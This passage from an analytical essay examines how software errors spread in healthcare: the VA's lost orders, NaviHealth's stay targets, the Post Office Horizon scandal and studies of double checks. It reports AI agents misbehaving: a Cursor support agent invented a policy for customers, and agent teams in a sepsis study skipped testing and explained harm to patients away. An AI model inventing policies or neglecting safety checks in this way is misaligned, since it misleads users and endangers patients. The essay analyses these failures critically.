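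In both experiments, people adjusted to what they thought the person evaluating them wanted. Being watched led the workers in Almog's experiment to avoid the AI, and it led the decision-makers in the Frankfurt and Berlin experiment to follow it.

### The missing comparison

No published study seems to have compared how people respond to the same wrong content given as an order and as advice. The closest is *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, which tested two styles of advice on 438 clinicians and 516 other people. Participants read about mental health emergencies online and decided whether to send medical help or the police. Without AI, their decisions showed no bias. Those who received prescriptive recommendations from a biased AI system chose the police more often when the person in crisis was an African-American or Muslim man. When the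 biased system only flagged a feature of the case and left the response to the participants, their decisions stayed unbiased.

The recommendations also swayed clinicians, despite their professional training. The result suggests that the trouble in Henderson came more from the protocol than from the flag, since a flag alone seems to leave people fairly free to use their own judgment.

Participants could reject the recommendation without explaining themselves, so the study compared advice with information and did not test orders. A flag and a recommendation also differ in content, because only the recommendation names an action. If flags influence people less than recommendations do when the software is wrong, they may also influence them less when it is right. That would be a drawback if people already depart from good software too often.

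*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) comes closer to the right method. It gave language models the same rule in several strengths, from "must" through "should" and "recommend" to a plain statement of information, and measured how often they complied. GPT-OSS, Qwen 3.5 and Llama 4 were insensitive to the wording, while Grok and DeepSeek showed the largest gap in compliance between a directive and plain information. Compliance fell sharply in all the models when they received a message in which a manager claimed to authorize an exemption. These results don't carry over to people, but researchers could vary the wording of instructions to nurses in the same way.

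They would also need to vary the burden of justification separately, because an order usually differs from advice in both respects. Four versions of each item would be enough. In this example, the correct dose is 10 milligrams.

| | Nurse can choose another dose freely | Nurse must give a reason for another dose |
|---|---|---|
| Worded as advice | "Consider 20 mg" | "Consider 20 mg", with a required explanation |
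| Worded as an order | "Give 20 mg" | "Give 20 mg", with a required explanation |

Nurses will catch fewer errors in the bottom row if the wording matters most, and fewer in the right-hand column if the burden matters most. In the second case, softer wording will help little in a hospital that demands explanations. The Toronto result suggests a third possibility, that nurses will resist a machine more when it gives orders.

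The researchers should ask the nurses afterwards what dose the screen showed and whether it seemed right, to distinguish those who deferred from those who never noticed the error. They should also mix in plenty of correct orders. Suppose nurses stop half of the wrong doses in one version and 35 percent in another. If each nurse judged a single wrong dose, the researchers would need about 170 nurses per version for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, or 680 across all four versions. That is more than 30 times as many nurses as Hofling telephoned, but fewer people than took part in the study of emergency decisions.

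## How one wrong instruction reaches many people

Each nurse in these experiments handled a single order, but software can issue the same wrong instruction hundreds of times before anyone connects the cases. People spread its mistakes further when they turn an estimate into a target, treat a record as proof, or pass on the software's output without saying where it came from.

### Orders that nobody received

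In October 2020, the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) medical center in Spokane, Washington, became the first in the VA to switch to a new records system from Cerner, which Oracle later bought. The VA Office of Inspector General's *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue* (2022) reports that the system sent thousands of clinicians' orders to a list, called the unknown queue, that the staff in Spokane couldn't see and didn't know existed. A clinician who ordered a scan or a follow-up visit had to choose a location from a drop-down menu, which included locations that the software had not linked to that kind of order. If the clinician picked one of these, the system accepted the order without a warning and filed it in the unknown queue.

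By the end of June 2021, the system had failed to deliver more than 11,000 orders, 8,531 of them for radiology. One of the undelivered orders came from a psychiatrist who wanted a follow-up visit in four weeks with a homeless veteran at risk of suicide. Nobody scheduled the visit. Six weeks after the first appointment, the veteran called a crisis line with a plan to kill himself, and a psychiatric unit admitted him.

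VA clinicians reviewed 1,286 of the 11,000 lost orders and identified 149 cases of harm, or 12 percent of the orders reviewed. They rated two cases as major, 52 as moderate and 95 as minor, which VA defines as involving no injury. The 12 percent figure applies to all 11,000 orders only if the reviewed orders were typical.

The clinicians had ordered the right care, but their orders never reached the staff who were meant to carry them out. No later check could catch the mistake, because a technician can't question an order that never arrives. Patients waiting for a call were best placed to notice. Four days after the switch, a radiology technician reported a lost order after patients asked about scans that nobody had scheduled. The next day, Cerner's support staff investigated and found more than 2,000 lost orders.

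VA's deputy secretary disputed the findings, arguing that orders go unfilled mainly because of human error, such as data entry mistakes. The VA Office of Inspector General replied that the old system warned clinicians when an order was invalid and did not let them sign it. The Inspector General's argument is stronger because the 1,286 reviewed orders came from 273 clinicians, and when that many people make the same mistake, the menu is the more likely cause.

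### Counting the people affected

A simple formula gives the size of such a failure:

people affected = instructions per day × share carrying the fault × chance that nobody catches it × days until discovery

The formula overstates the number of people if some receive several faulty instructions. One VA patient, for example, had 29 orders in the queue. The last term has to count the days until somebody fixes the fault, not just until somebody finds it. Cerner's staff found the queue within a week, but clinicians could still choose the unlinked locations until September 2021, when the company removed them.

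Suppose a hospital issues 1,000 drug orders a day. Its physicians make unrelated slips in 1 percent of them, and staff catch half, so five wrong orders a day reach patients. The hospital then installs software that prevents 80 percent of these slips, so only one a day reaches a patient. But an update gives the software a wrong default dose for a common drug, which affects 2 percent of all orders. The dose looks plausible, so staff catch only 30 percent of these errors, and 14 a day reach patients.

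| | Wrong orders per day | Chance that nobody catches one | Reaching patients per day | Days | Total reaching patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered slips, no software | 10 | 50% | 5 | 365 | 1,825 |
| Scattered slips that remain with software | 2 | 50% | 1 | 365 | 365 |
| Shared fault, fixed after 10 days | 20 | 70% | 14 | 10 | 140 |
| Shared fault, fixed after 100 days | 20 | 70% | 14 | 100 | 1,400 |

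If the hospital fixes the fault after 10 days, 505 wrong orders reach patients that year, compared with 1,825 without the software. The two totals are equal if the fault lasts about 104 days. If it lasts all year, 5,475 wrong orders reach patients, three times the physicians' total without the software. The harm from the shared fault depends mostly on how long it lasts, whereas the physicians' scattered slips add up to nearly the same number every year.

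The two kinds of error also produce different daily counts. If the slips are independent, a hospital that averages five a day will see 15 or more in a day about once every 12 years. A shared fault makes 15 the daily average for as long as it lasts. A hospital can staff for the independent slips, but a shared fault may bring in many injured patients at once.

Hadfield and Koh describe a similar difference in markets where AI agents shop for people. If the agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero, they need not distort prices in a large market, but they can if many agents favor the same marketplace. In medicine, even independent mistakes can cause harm, because one patient's underdose doesn't offset another's overdose.

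### When an estimate becomes a target

An error can spread even when the software works correctly. A reasonable estimate can become a wrong instruction if managers expect their staff to meet it.

Ross and Herman (2023), reporting for the health news site STAT, found evidence of this at NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the largest US health insurer, UnitedHealth Group. NaviHealth manages nursing home stays for people on Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public insurance for older Americans. Its algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need to stay by comparing them with six million earlier patients. Several former employees said the algorithm had helped them understand what patients were likely to need.

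Internal documents show that the company then turned the estimate into a performance goal. In 2022, it told case managers to keep their patients' stays within 3 percent of the predicted number of days. In 2023, it cut the margin to less than 1 percent. Amber Lynch, a former case manager, said NaviHealth fired her for missing this and other goals and for filing paperwork late.

The goal applied to a case manager's patients as a group, so ten patients predicted to stay 100 days in total could stay 101. One case manager had 27 patients and received a prediction of 17 days for one of them. If all 27 had the same prediction, the group would have fewer than five extra days. A single patient who caught pneumonia could use those up, unless others left early.

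A prediction of recovery time based on an average will be too short for many patients, even if it is right on average. It does little harm when staff use it as an estimate, because they can see how the patient is doing and adjust. But if staff are expected to meet it as a target, it becomes a wrong instruction for every patient who recovers more slowly than predicted. Ruth Etzioni, a biostatistician, told STAT that the neediest patients would suffer.

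Dolores Millam, who had a UnitedHealthcare plan, broke her leg in 2020, and her doctor told her to keep her weight off it for at least six weeks. The algorithm predicted a stay of 15 days, and the insurer ended payment soon after that. She stayed for nearly three months, and her bill came to almost $40,000. A judge later ruled that the insurer should pay it. According to federal records, insurers or outside reviewers eventually reverse most denials of skilled nursing care. But these reversals often come too late to help, and each corrects one patient's case without changing the target.

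UnitedHealth says it neither uses the tool to deny care nor encourages employees to do so. It told STAT that medical directors make these decisions under Medicare's rules. It also said that the 1 percent goal was one of several measures and did not apply to individual patients. A company spokesperson told KFF Health News that the predictions "are estimates only". When patients' families sued in November 2023, the company told Healthcare Dive that the lawsuit had no merit.

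The problem can remain even if these statements are true. A physician may make every final decision, but case managers consider their own targets when choosing which patients to argue for. The documents establish that the target existed, but not how many patients lost care because of it. The accounts of pressure come from a few former employees.

Following a target can also hide its errors. If staff discharge patients on the predicted day, the records will make the predictions look accurate. If NaviHealth adds those stays to its database, later predictions will be based partly on discharges that earlier predictions caused. Obermeyer, the health algorithm researcher at Berkeley, told STAT that patients leave nursing homes for many reasons other than recovery, such as running out of money, and that the algorithm learns from those departures too.

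### A colleague's message and a machine's guess

In 2022, Gloria Bent's husband was in a Connecticut nursing facility after brain surgery. His doctors had said he would need eight weeks of rehabilitation. According to Ross and Herman, Bent said that someone from NaviHealth called her before the facility's clinicians had evaluated him and gave her a discharge date about halfway through those eight weeks. The caller told her to arrange long-term care by then or, if she wanted to care for him at home, to consider moving, because her house was not wheelchair accessible.

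The caller didn't mention an algorithm or explain how the company had arrived at the date. Bent then told the nursing staff, so an estimate that apparently came from software had passed through two people and sounded like a decision. NaviHealth didn't respond directly to her account, but said its policy is to run the algorithm after the facility evaluates the patient. The company later dropped the date.

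If Bent had known that a program had compared her husband with earlier patients, she could have asked how many of them had just had brain surgery. The charge nurse in Henderson at least told Hart about the alert, so he knew what he was arguing against.

Leaving out the source can also make one guess look like two independent opinions. Suppose a nurse thinks a dose is as likely to be right as wrong. Two colleagues, each right 80 percent of the time, then tell her it is correct. If they worked it out separately, she can be about 94 percent sure. If both repeated an answer from the same software, which is also right 80 percent of the time, she should be only 80 percent sure. She can't tell which figure applies unless they say where the dose came from.

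AI agents can create this confusion without a human messenger. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI support agent at Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool. The agent signed its replies "Sam" and told customers that a login bug came from a rule limiting them to one device. Cursor had no such rule. Customers took the reply as an official statement, and some reportedly canceled their subscriptions.

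### A record that becomes proof

At UCSF, a barcode scanner made a boy's overdose look correct because it checked his tablets against a mistaken order. The British Post Office made a similar mistake on a national scale with Horizon, the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied for its branches. Faults in Horizon could make a branch appear short of money, and the Post Office treated these apparent shortfalls as evidence against the people who worked there. *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) reports that hundreds of postmasters, managers and assistants were wrongly accused of theft and fraud.

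The Post Office brought prosecutions from 2000 until the autumn of 2013, according to the first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025). It estimates that courts convicted about 1,000 people in the period it covers, The Independent reports. The inquiry's chairman, Sir Wyn Williams, does not rule out "a real possibility" that Horizon contributed to 13 suicides. BCS (2025), the UK's professional body for computing, puts wrongful prosecutions between 1999 and 2015 at more than 900.

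The affected postmasters often had good reason to doubt the record, because they knew they had not taken the money. But the record also made them suspects, so the Post Office could dismiss their objections as lies. In court, they had to cast doubt on a system they had little means of inspecting, because English law presumes that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. BCS and other organizations have called for a review of this presumption, and the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on it in 2025.

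The Post Office was in a much better position to find the fault. *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* (Payne, 2025) reports the inquiry's conclusion that Post Office leaders should have realized the system had faults, but kept pretending in prosecutions that its figures were always right. In the formula, discovery must therefore mean discovery by someone able and willing to stop the harm.

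The slow pace of the convictions may also have helped hide the pattern. A thousand convictions over about 14 years is roughly 70 a year across the whole country, so each could look like an ordinary theft case. In Spokane, by contrast, the system lost so many orders at once that patients were asking about them within days. The terms of the formula are therefore connected, because a fault that affects only a few people a day can last for years and end up harming more people than a conspicuous one.

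### Errors that cross organizations

When AI agents work together, an error can pass through several of them before it reaches a person. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) notes that one agent's output often becomes another's input, so mistakes can grow and become hard to trace. The paper synthesizes other people's research and doesn't measure how often this happens.

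In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) examine how control changes when agents belong to different organizations. An organization that runs all the agents can change or stop any of them. If several organizations share a platform under agreed rules, each directly controls only its own agents. On the open internet, nobody has authority over the whole system. Reid and colleagues conclude that interactions between agents can produce failures that no single organization's controls can address.

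Suppose a hospital's agent drafts a prescription with the wrong dose. A pharmacy's agent fills it, an insurer's agent records the dose as the patient's usual one, and an agent at another clinic copies it from the insurer. When the hospital finds the mistake and fixes its agent, the other three organizations still have the wrong dose, and the insurer's record makes it look normal. The hospital also has to withdraw the instruction, but it may not know who has a copy.

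A software fault may reach a new organization without any warning from those who already know about it. The VA Office of Inspector General found that Cerner's customers had discussed problems with the unknown queue on an online help forum as early as 2014. Company leaders said every client had such a queue. The inspectors found no evidence that Cerner gave VA usable information about it before the switch in Spokane, and staff there learned of it when orders went missing.

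The public record of agent failures is growing, but it doesn't yet show how often errors spread this way. Wang and Zhu's team collected 695 incidents from two public databases and sorted them into 12 overlapping types. In 224 incidents, people couldn't tell where information came from or whether a person had checked it. In 38 incidents, classed as "limited visibility", users couldn't tell what an agent was doing, had done or planned to do. Half of those 38 involved agents that worked largely on their own, but the 38 are not a count of errors that spread unseen. The team warns that its figures describe what the public record contains, not how common each failure is. Its check of a sample of the excluded records suggests that it missed about 230 more incidents.

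In one incident from the collection, an agent from Lovable, a company whose software builds apps from written requests, wrote an access check that let in the people it should have blocked. Nobody noticed, and the flaw went out in more than 170 apps. If 170 programmers had written the checks separately, some would probably have made mistakes, but not all the same one.

### Finding and fixing a shared fault

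Because those apps had the same flaw, someone who found it in one could look for it in all the others. This is the best argument for letting software issue instructions despite the risk of a shared fault. A hospital that investigates one physician's misplaced decimal point learns little about where the next error will be, but a hospital that learns of a software fault can trace every order it affected. In Spokane, a single report led to the discovery of more than 2,000 lost orders within a day. If paper forms had gone missing on the way to the radiology department, the staff would have had no list to search.

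People who catch a repeated error can also help others find it. In the worked example, staff catch six of the 20 faulty orders each day. If they report just one catch in 20, the hospital will receive a report about the same drug and dose roughly every three days. If it acts on the third report, it will fix the fault after about ten days, by which time about 140 wrong orders will have reached patients. If 50 hospitals use the same software and pool their reports, they will have about 15 reports on the first day. But nurses often correct an order without telling anyone, and those catches don't help the hospital find the fault.

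An audit can find a fault that nobody has reported. If a fault affects 2 percent of orders, a random sample of 149 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one affected order. If it affects one order in 1,000, the same chance requires a sample of nearly 3,000, and the auditor still has to recognize the error. Deliberate tests work better for rare faults. If someone in Spokane had entered a trial order for every location on the menu before the switch and checked whether each one arrived, the test should have exposed the unlinked locations before they affected a patient.

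VA's experience also shows that a central correction may not work everywhere at once. Cerner removed the unlinked locations in September 2021 and added a warning for clinicians in February 2022. In June, the VA executive in charge said the work was complete and the queue held 28 orders on average. The VA Office of Inspector General had checked that morning and found 522 across six medical centers. The corrections had clearly not eliminated the problem, though a count from one day can't show how much they had helped, particularly since more hospitals had adopted the system by then.

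Repairing software doesn't help the people it has already affected. VA clinicians spent more than 450 hours reviewing 1,286 orders for harm, and a manager estimated that the facility's staff needed another 597 hours to finish the work. Together, that is about 50 minutes per order.

An audit also has to compare the system with something outside it. Ross and Herman report that NaviHealth's managers audited case managers' conversations with patients to keep discharges on schedule. Such an audit can find patients who stayed longer than predicted, but not those who went home too soon. To find those patients, an auditor would have to ask whether they could get to the bathroom on their own on the day the payments stopped.

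## Does a second checker add protection?

An audit finds errors after they have reached people, so hospitals also have a second person check the first person's work to stop errors beforehand. In theory, this is very effective. If each checker catches 80 percent of errors and their misses are unrelated, one checker lets 20 out of 100 errors through, while two let through only four.

But the second checker may tend to miss the same errors. If she misses 70 percent of what the first one missed, 14 errors get through. Both may also take less care because each knows the other is also checking. If each catches only 60 percent, 16 get through, even when their misses are unrelated.

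| | Missed by the first checker, per 100 errors | Share of those that the second also misses | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 20 | n/a | 20 |
| Two, unrelated misses | 20 | 20% | 4 |
| Two, overlapping misses | 20 | 70% | 14 |
| Two, both less careful | 40 | 40% | 16 |
| Two, both less careful, overlapping misses | 40 | 70% | 28 |

In the last row, the pair does worse than one careful person. With that much overlap, the first checker's catch rate only has to fall from 80 percent to about 71 percent before the second checker adds no protection.

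Two people who check separately still tend to miss the same errors, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose half of the errors are easy and half are hard, and any checker catches 98 percent of the easy ones and 62 percent of the hard ones, or 80 percent overall. Two checkers will then let about seven errors in 100 through, nearly all of them hard ones, instead of the four expected if every error were equally hard to catch.

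### What makes checks fail together

Pfeiffer (2020) defines a check as a comparison of information from two or more different sources, such as a prescription and the label on a bag of chemotherapy. Noticing that the prescription is wrong takes critical thinking, which Pfeiffer treats as a separate activity. Two nurses can therefore compare the label with the prescription correctly and still give the wrong dose. The barcode scan at UCSF also couldn't detect that an order was wrong.

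Checks also fail together when everyone relies on the same screen or summary. Advocate Health's agent, for example, summarizes a patient's record for the pharmacist who verifies the orders. Suppose the physician who approved the order read the same summary, and that out of 100 cases where the dose is too high for the patient's kidneys, the summary omits the kidney disease in 10. If each catches 80 percent of the wrong doses when the summary mentions the disease and none when it doesn't, nearly 14 of the 100 get through. A third checker with the same summary would only reduce that to about 11. If the pharmacist instead opened the full chart every time, fewer than six would get through.

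A colleague's confidence can have a similar effect. Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, tested pairs of nurses in a simulation with planted errors. In some pairs, one nurse suspected an error and the other reassured her that nothing was wrong. A nurse who would have stopped if working alone can go ahead because she asked for a second opinion, particularly if the other nurse is more experienced.

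### Two nurses at the bedside

Johanna Westbrook, who directs a health safety research center at Macquarie University, wants hospitals to stop requiring two nurses to check a medicine. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) relies heavily on a study in which her team watched 298 nurses give more than 5,100 doses at a children's hospital. The hospital required an independent double check for nearly 70 percent of the doses, which meant the second nurse had to do the check without hearing the first nurse's answer. Nurses checked independently for 1 percent of those doses. For 93 percent, they shared information as they went, which researchers call a primed check. For instance, one nurse might tell the other the name of the drug, and the other would then look for that name.

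Where the hospital required a double check, nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses when they completed it and 71 when they did not. Those rates are high because the team counted any departure from the order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. The comparison is imprecise because nurses skipped or failed to finish the check for only 231 doses. After adjustment for differences between the nurses, patients and wards, the results are compatible with double-checking lowering the odds of an error by a third or raising them by a fifth.

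A more important limit here is that the study measured each dose mainly against the prescriber's order. If the order was wrong and the nurse followed it accurately, the study would usually have counted no error. It therefore shows whether a second nurse catches the first one's slips, but provides little evidence about whether she catches a wrong instruction.

Nurses did better when they decided for themselves whether to ask for a check. For doses that did not require one, they made 29 errors per 100 when they chose to double-check and 37 when they didn't. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask, which suggests some asked because they were unsure. A nurse with a doubt gives her colleague something specific to think about. This may also be why nearly all the nurses in Rank and Jacobson's experiment, who could consult one another, refused the overdose.

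A required check gives the second nurse no such reason to think. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's hospital units, found that nurses used primed checks to satisfy a rule that two nurses sign for each medicine. One nurse explained why she saw no need to repeat the whole process for a familiar dose: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". That is reasonable if someone checked the dose properly on Wednesday, but otherwise two nurses could sign for the same wrong dose every shift.

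Nurses also have practical reasons to hurry. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, lists interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded work areas and the lack of an available second nurse. Even in a simulation about opioid safety, *Opioid Room of Horrors*, participants typically completed only one of the seven steps in a double check, and just under half checked the dose.

### What the trials found

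*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies and found insufficient evidence that two checkers were better than one. Only three of the studies were of good quality. One linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and one measured only how often nurses followed the double-checking rule. None of the 13 measured whether double-checking reduced harm.

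PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them* replied that all seven studies that had tested the question found fewer errors with a double check. Both sides can be right if the reply counted the studies that found fewer errors, while the reviewers asked whether chance could explain each result. If double-checking made no difference, seven unbiased studies would all favor it less than 1 percent of the time. But several of the seven were weak, and nurses who choose to double-check may be more careful anyway.

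Randomized trials avoid that last problem. In a simulation by Douglass and colleagues, 7 of the 21 pairs assigned to double-checking identified errors, compared with 2 of the 22 assigned to single-checking. The result is encouraging, but with so few pairs the difference could be due to chance, and most of the double-checking pairs still missed the errors.

Westbrook's team ran a larger simulation, published in March 2026, in which 82 nurses from two children's hospitals gave medicines with planted errors. This time the researchers had the nurses check independently. The table also shows the rate each group would have reached if the two nurses' misses had been unrelated and neither nurse had become less careful.

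| Nurses | Errors caught by one nurse | Errors caught by a pair | Expected if misses were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66% | 78% | 89% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73% | 67% | 93% |
| Five years or more | 63% | 83% | 86% |

The experienced nurses came close to the ideal. The less experienced ones gained nothing from a second check, and their drop from 73 to 67 percent is small enough to be chance. Across all nurses, the second check caught about a third of the errors one nurse would have missed, when it could have caught two-thirds.

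Part of the shortfall came from social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task. The less experienced nurses caught 26 percent more errors when they checked alone than when they checked first in a pair. Westbrook writes that nurses were 10 percent less likely to detect the planted errors when working in pairs than when working alone. That figure must refer to each nurse's own performance, because the pairs as a whole caught more.

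So it is fair to call the double checks that nurses usually do "ineffective", but not every double check they could do. Westbrook answers that nurses overwhelmingly said independent checks were not feasible on a busy ward. Time is a serious objection. *Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention (SAM-I)* (Fylan, Lawton and colleagues, 2026) cites an average of 6.4 minutes per check in the Sydney study, or about 133 nursing hours a day for that one hospital. Westbrook's article gives about 300 hours, based on more daily doses.

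Whether that time is well spent depends on how often the first nurse faces a dangerous error. At 6.4 minutes each, 1,000 double checks take 107 hours. If one dose in 100 contains a dangerous error, those checks would catch about one error that a single nurse would have missed, at the rates in the simulation. If five doses in 100 do, they would catch nearly six. This is a reason to save independent checks for the riskiest drugs and calculations, and to have experienced nurses do them.

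Some hospitals already require fewer double checks. A children's intensive care unit in the United States stopped requiring them for high-risk drugs and followed 4,417 children over 40 months. According to Westbrook, errors, deaths and lengths of stay did not increase. She doesn't say how the unit counted errors, which matters because staff report only a fraction of them.

In Britain, Fylan and colleagues plan to replace routine double checks with single checks in six services across three hospital trusts. New and temporary nurses will have the option of a "supported" check, in which a nurse does the work herself and discusses one specific point, such as a difficult calculation, with a colleague. Hospitals may still want two people to handle opioids, because double-checking also makes the drugs harder to steal.

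### Crews with an automated aid

These trials planted errors in ordinary nursing work. When a machine makes the mistake, two people may both defer to it. The psychologist Linda Skitka studied this for NASA using simulated flight tasks. Her paper *Automation* first describes people working alone. Eighty students tracked a target with a joystick, watched gauges and reported their position on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six events out of 100, and on six occasions it told people to do something that the gauges or map contradicted. The researchers had told them that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments never were.

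Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.2. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.9 of the six wrong directions, and only one person followed none. Yet they underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that about 82 percent of its directions were right when 94 percent were. The aid still helped overall, since students who had it responded correctly to 89 of the 100 events and the others to 84.

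*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) then compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were just as likely to miss events that the automation failed to announce and to follow its wrong directions. If each crew member missed 41 percent of unannounced events, as the students did, and their misses were independent, the crew should have missed only about 17 percent. Presumably both partners were waiting for the same prompts.

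Training people about automation bias made them follow fewer wrong directions, but they missed as many events as before when the automation failed to announce them. This makes sense because a direction prompts a trained person to check the gauges, and she gets no such prompt when the automation misses an event. A hospital that trains nurses to question its software might likewise find that they carry out fewer wrong orders but still miss as many problems that the software doesn't flag.

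The failure extends beyond students and nurses. Fylan and colleagues cite a 2023 review of high-risk industries, including aviation and chemical processing, which found that two people checking a task detected errors no better than one.

### Checking an "AI employee"

How an employer describes the software can also affect how carefully people check its work. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), the Boston Consulting Group research on blaming AI teammates, includes an experiment with 813 human resources and finance managers. Each had 20 minutes to review the same five documents, which contained planted errors. The researchers told some managers that the documents had been drafted with an AI tool, others that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and the rest that the author was Alex, a human employee who reported to them.

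Across all the managers, the label made no detectable difference, but it did among those whose organizations already listed AI agents on their organizational or workflow charts (23 percent of managers in the wider survey). In that group, managers who thought ALEX-3 had written the documents scored about 0.37 for accuracy, 16 percent lower than the 0.44 scored by those who thought they were checking a tool's output. The score combines the share of errors a manager caught with the share of the manager's objections that were correct, and both were lower. The human employee's name caused no such drop.

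These managers were also more likely to pass the documents on for another review (72 percent did, compared with 50 percent). The researchers paid managers for requesting a review if they had caught less than half of the errors and penalized them if they had caught more, so a manager who knew she had done a poor job was right to ask. When another review cost nothing, nearly everyone asked for one. In an office, though, the next reviewer knows that a manager has already seen the document and may also check it less carefully.

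Managers in the same group assigned about nine percentage points less accountability for the documents to themselves, and eight points more to the AI system, when it was described as an "employee". This fits the idea that they checked less because the work no longer felt like theirs. The exact size of these effects is uncertain. If the group made up the same share of participants in the experiment as in the survey, only about 60 of its members saw each version.

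The hospital, not the nurse, decides where its software goes on the organizational chart. If the hospital introduces a drafting agent as a new colleague, reviewers may check the agent's drafts less carefully and ask more often for someone else to look at them.

### Teams of AI agents

AI agents can also check less when they work in a team. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build a program that would decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It couldn't meet both goals, so the agents had to decide which one to give up.

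A single agent and a team of nine agents, made up of a project manager and eight coders, each wrote a program to catch sepsis cases. All nine ran on the same model. With Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, the team's program caught a smaller share of the cases than the single agent's, by 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. The team's program met the budget goal better because it saved money by treating fewer people.

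The researchers had another model read the agents' transcripts. Teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, less likely to notice that it would harm patients, and less likely to fix the problem if they noticed it. Some agents explained the harm away or left it to a teammate. In a statistical analysis, differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84 percent of the gap, which is good evidence that diffusion of responsibility was a large part of the problem. These differences explained much less of the gap on a second task, recommending news articles.

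Adding reviewers did not reliably close the gap, even when the researchers told them to test whether each piece of work kept the whole system safe. The researchers tried giving each coder a reviewer, having the coders review one another, and having the project manager review everything. A group chat helped some models but did not reliably close the gap either.

The most reliable remedy combined a written safety document with a safety lead, a single coder who was responsible for the safety of the finished program and could change any file. The document made the agents more cautious, and the lead brought testing and fixing back to roughly the level of an agent working alone. Reviewers, by contrast, could each approve a piece of the program and leave the whole untested.

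The study used only Anthropic's models, so other companies' agents may behave differently. Its findings still give a hospital that runs several agents reason to doubt that a reviewing agent makes the others safe. If one agent drafts a medication order, another checks it for drug interactions and a third schedules it, each can do its part well while nobody checks whether this patient should have the drug.

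### People and agents who see different things

Cross-checking avoids some of these problems. People with different roles and information examine one another's actions and assumptions, so they are less likely to miss the same errors. For example, a pharmacist who knows the laboratory results and a nurse who can see the patient are cross-checking when they discuss a dose, while two nurses who read the same label are only repeating a check.

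*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually detailed record of cross-checking between a person and AI agents. It describes three sessions at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, in which one scientist and a team of agents used X-rays to map films of tiny crystals. A lead agent turned the scientist's goals into tasks, and other agents ran the instrument, analyzed the data, chose where to measure next and drew the results. The sessions lasted more than 50 hours in all, and the team kept every message. AI models then traced who introduced each corrected error, who caught it and who fixed it.

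At least two participants were involved in 59 to 68 percent of the corrections. The same participant made, caught and fixed the error in only 7 to 13 percent. The lead agent introduced about half of the errors and caught many of its own. The scientist wrote less than 1 percent of the text but caught 8 to 18 percent of the corrected errors, depending on the session.

The agents also caught the scientist's mistakes. The lead agent noticed that the scientist had given them the wrong data folder. It also questioned a measurement that was off by a factor of ten, and the analysis agent confirmed the error. In the second session, the lead agent had less working memory, and the software had to condense its history 21 times. The specialized agents then corrected many of the lead agent's statements about their own programs, which they knew better than it did.

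The record contains only errors that somebody caught, so it can't show what share of all errors the team stopped or whether a scientist working with human colleagues would have stopped more. It also covers only one scientist at one instrument. It is useful because it shows what each participant was looking at when they noticed a problem. The agents usually found errors in code and logs, while the scientist often found them by asking whether the results made physical sense.

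In the third session, for example, the team set the minimum distance between measurements to 0.01 millimeters. The lead agent checked the setting and confirmed it. But the scientist looked at a map of the measurements and saw that they were still on a grid with points 0.05 millimeters apart. The agent that chose the positions then found and corrected the fault in its code. The setting had been right, so a second agent checking it would also have confirmed it.

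## Do warnings and hard stops work?

Hospitals also use order entry software to check orders. It can compare each new order with the patient's allergies, other drugs and laboratory results, and show an alert when something looks wrong. The software applies the same test to every order, but an alert helps the patient only if the person who sees it acts on it.

People tend to pay less attention to warnings when most of them prove useless, which researchers call alert fatigue. Suppose 5 of every 100 alerts point to a real danger. A physician who dismisses all 100 is right 95 times but misses every real danger. She will see little reason to change, because most of her patients will be fine and any harm may appear days later.

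Those numbers are plausible. Pharmaceutical Press describes a study of an emergency department in which only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3 percent) over ten months were clinically appropriate. Staff overrode, or went ahead despite, more than 90 percent of the alerts, and the study found most of their responses appropriate.

Dismissing every alert is still a bad policy. If it takes 20 seconds to read an alert properly, reading all 100 takes about 33 minutes, or less than seven minutes for each danger found. Having two nurses check every dose takes far more time per danger found. But the physician has to find those 33 minutes on a busy day, and 95 of the 100 alerts will reveal no danger.

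### Which overrides do harm

van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry*, reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 percent of drug safety alerts. The rate has hardly changed since. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, pooled the studies of alerts about drugs that interact and arrived at 80 percent, with individual studies ranging from 55 to 96.

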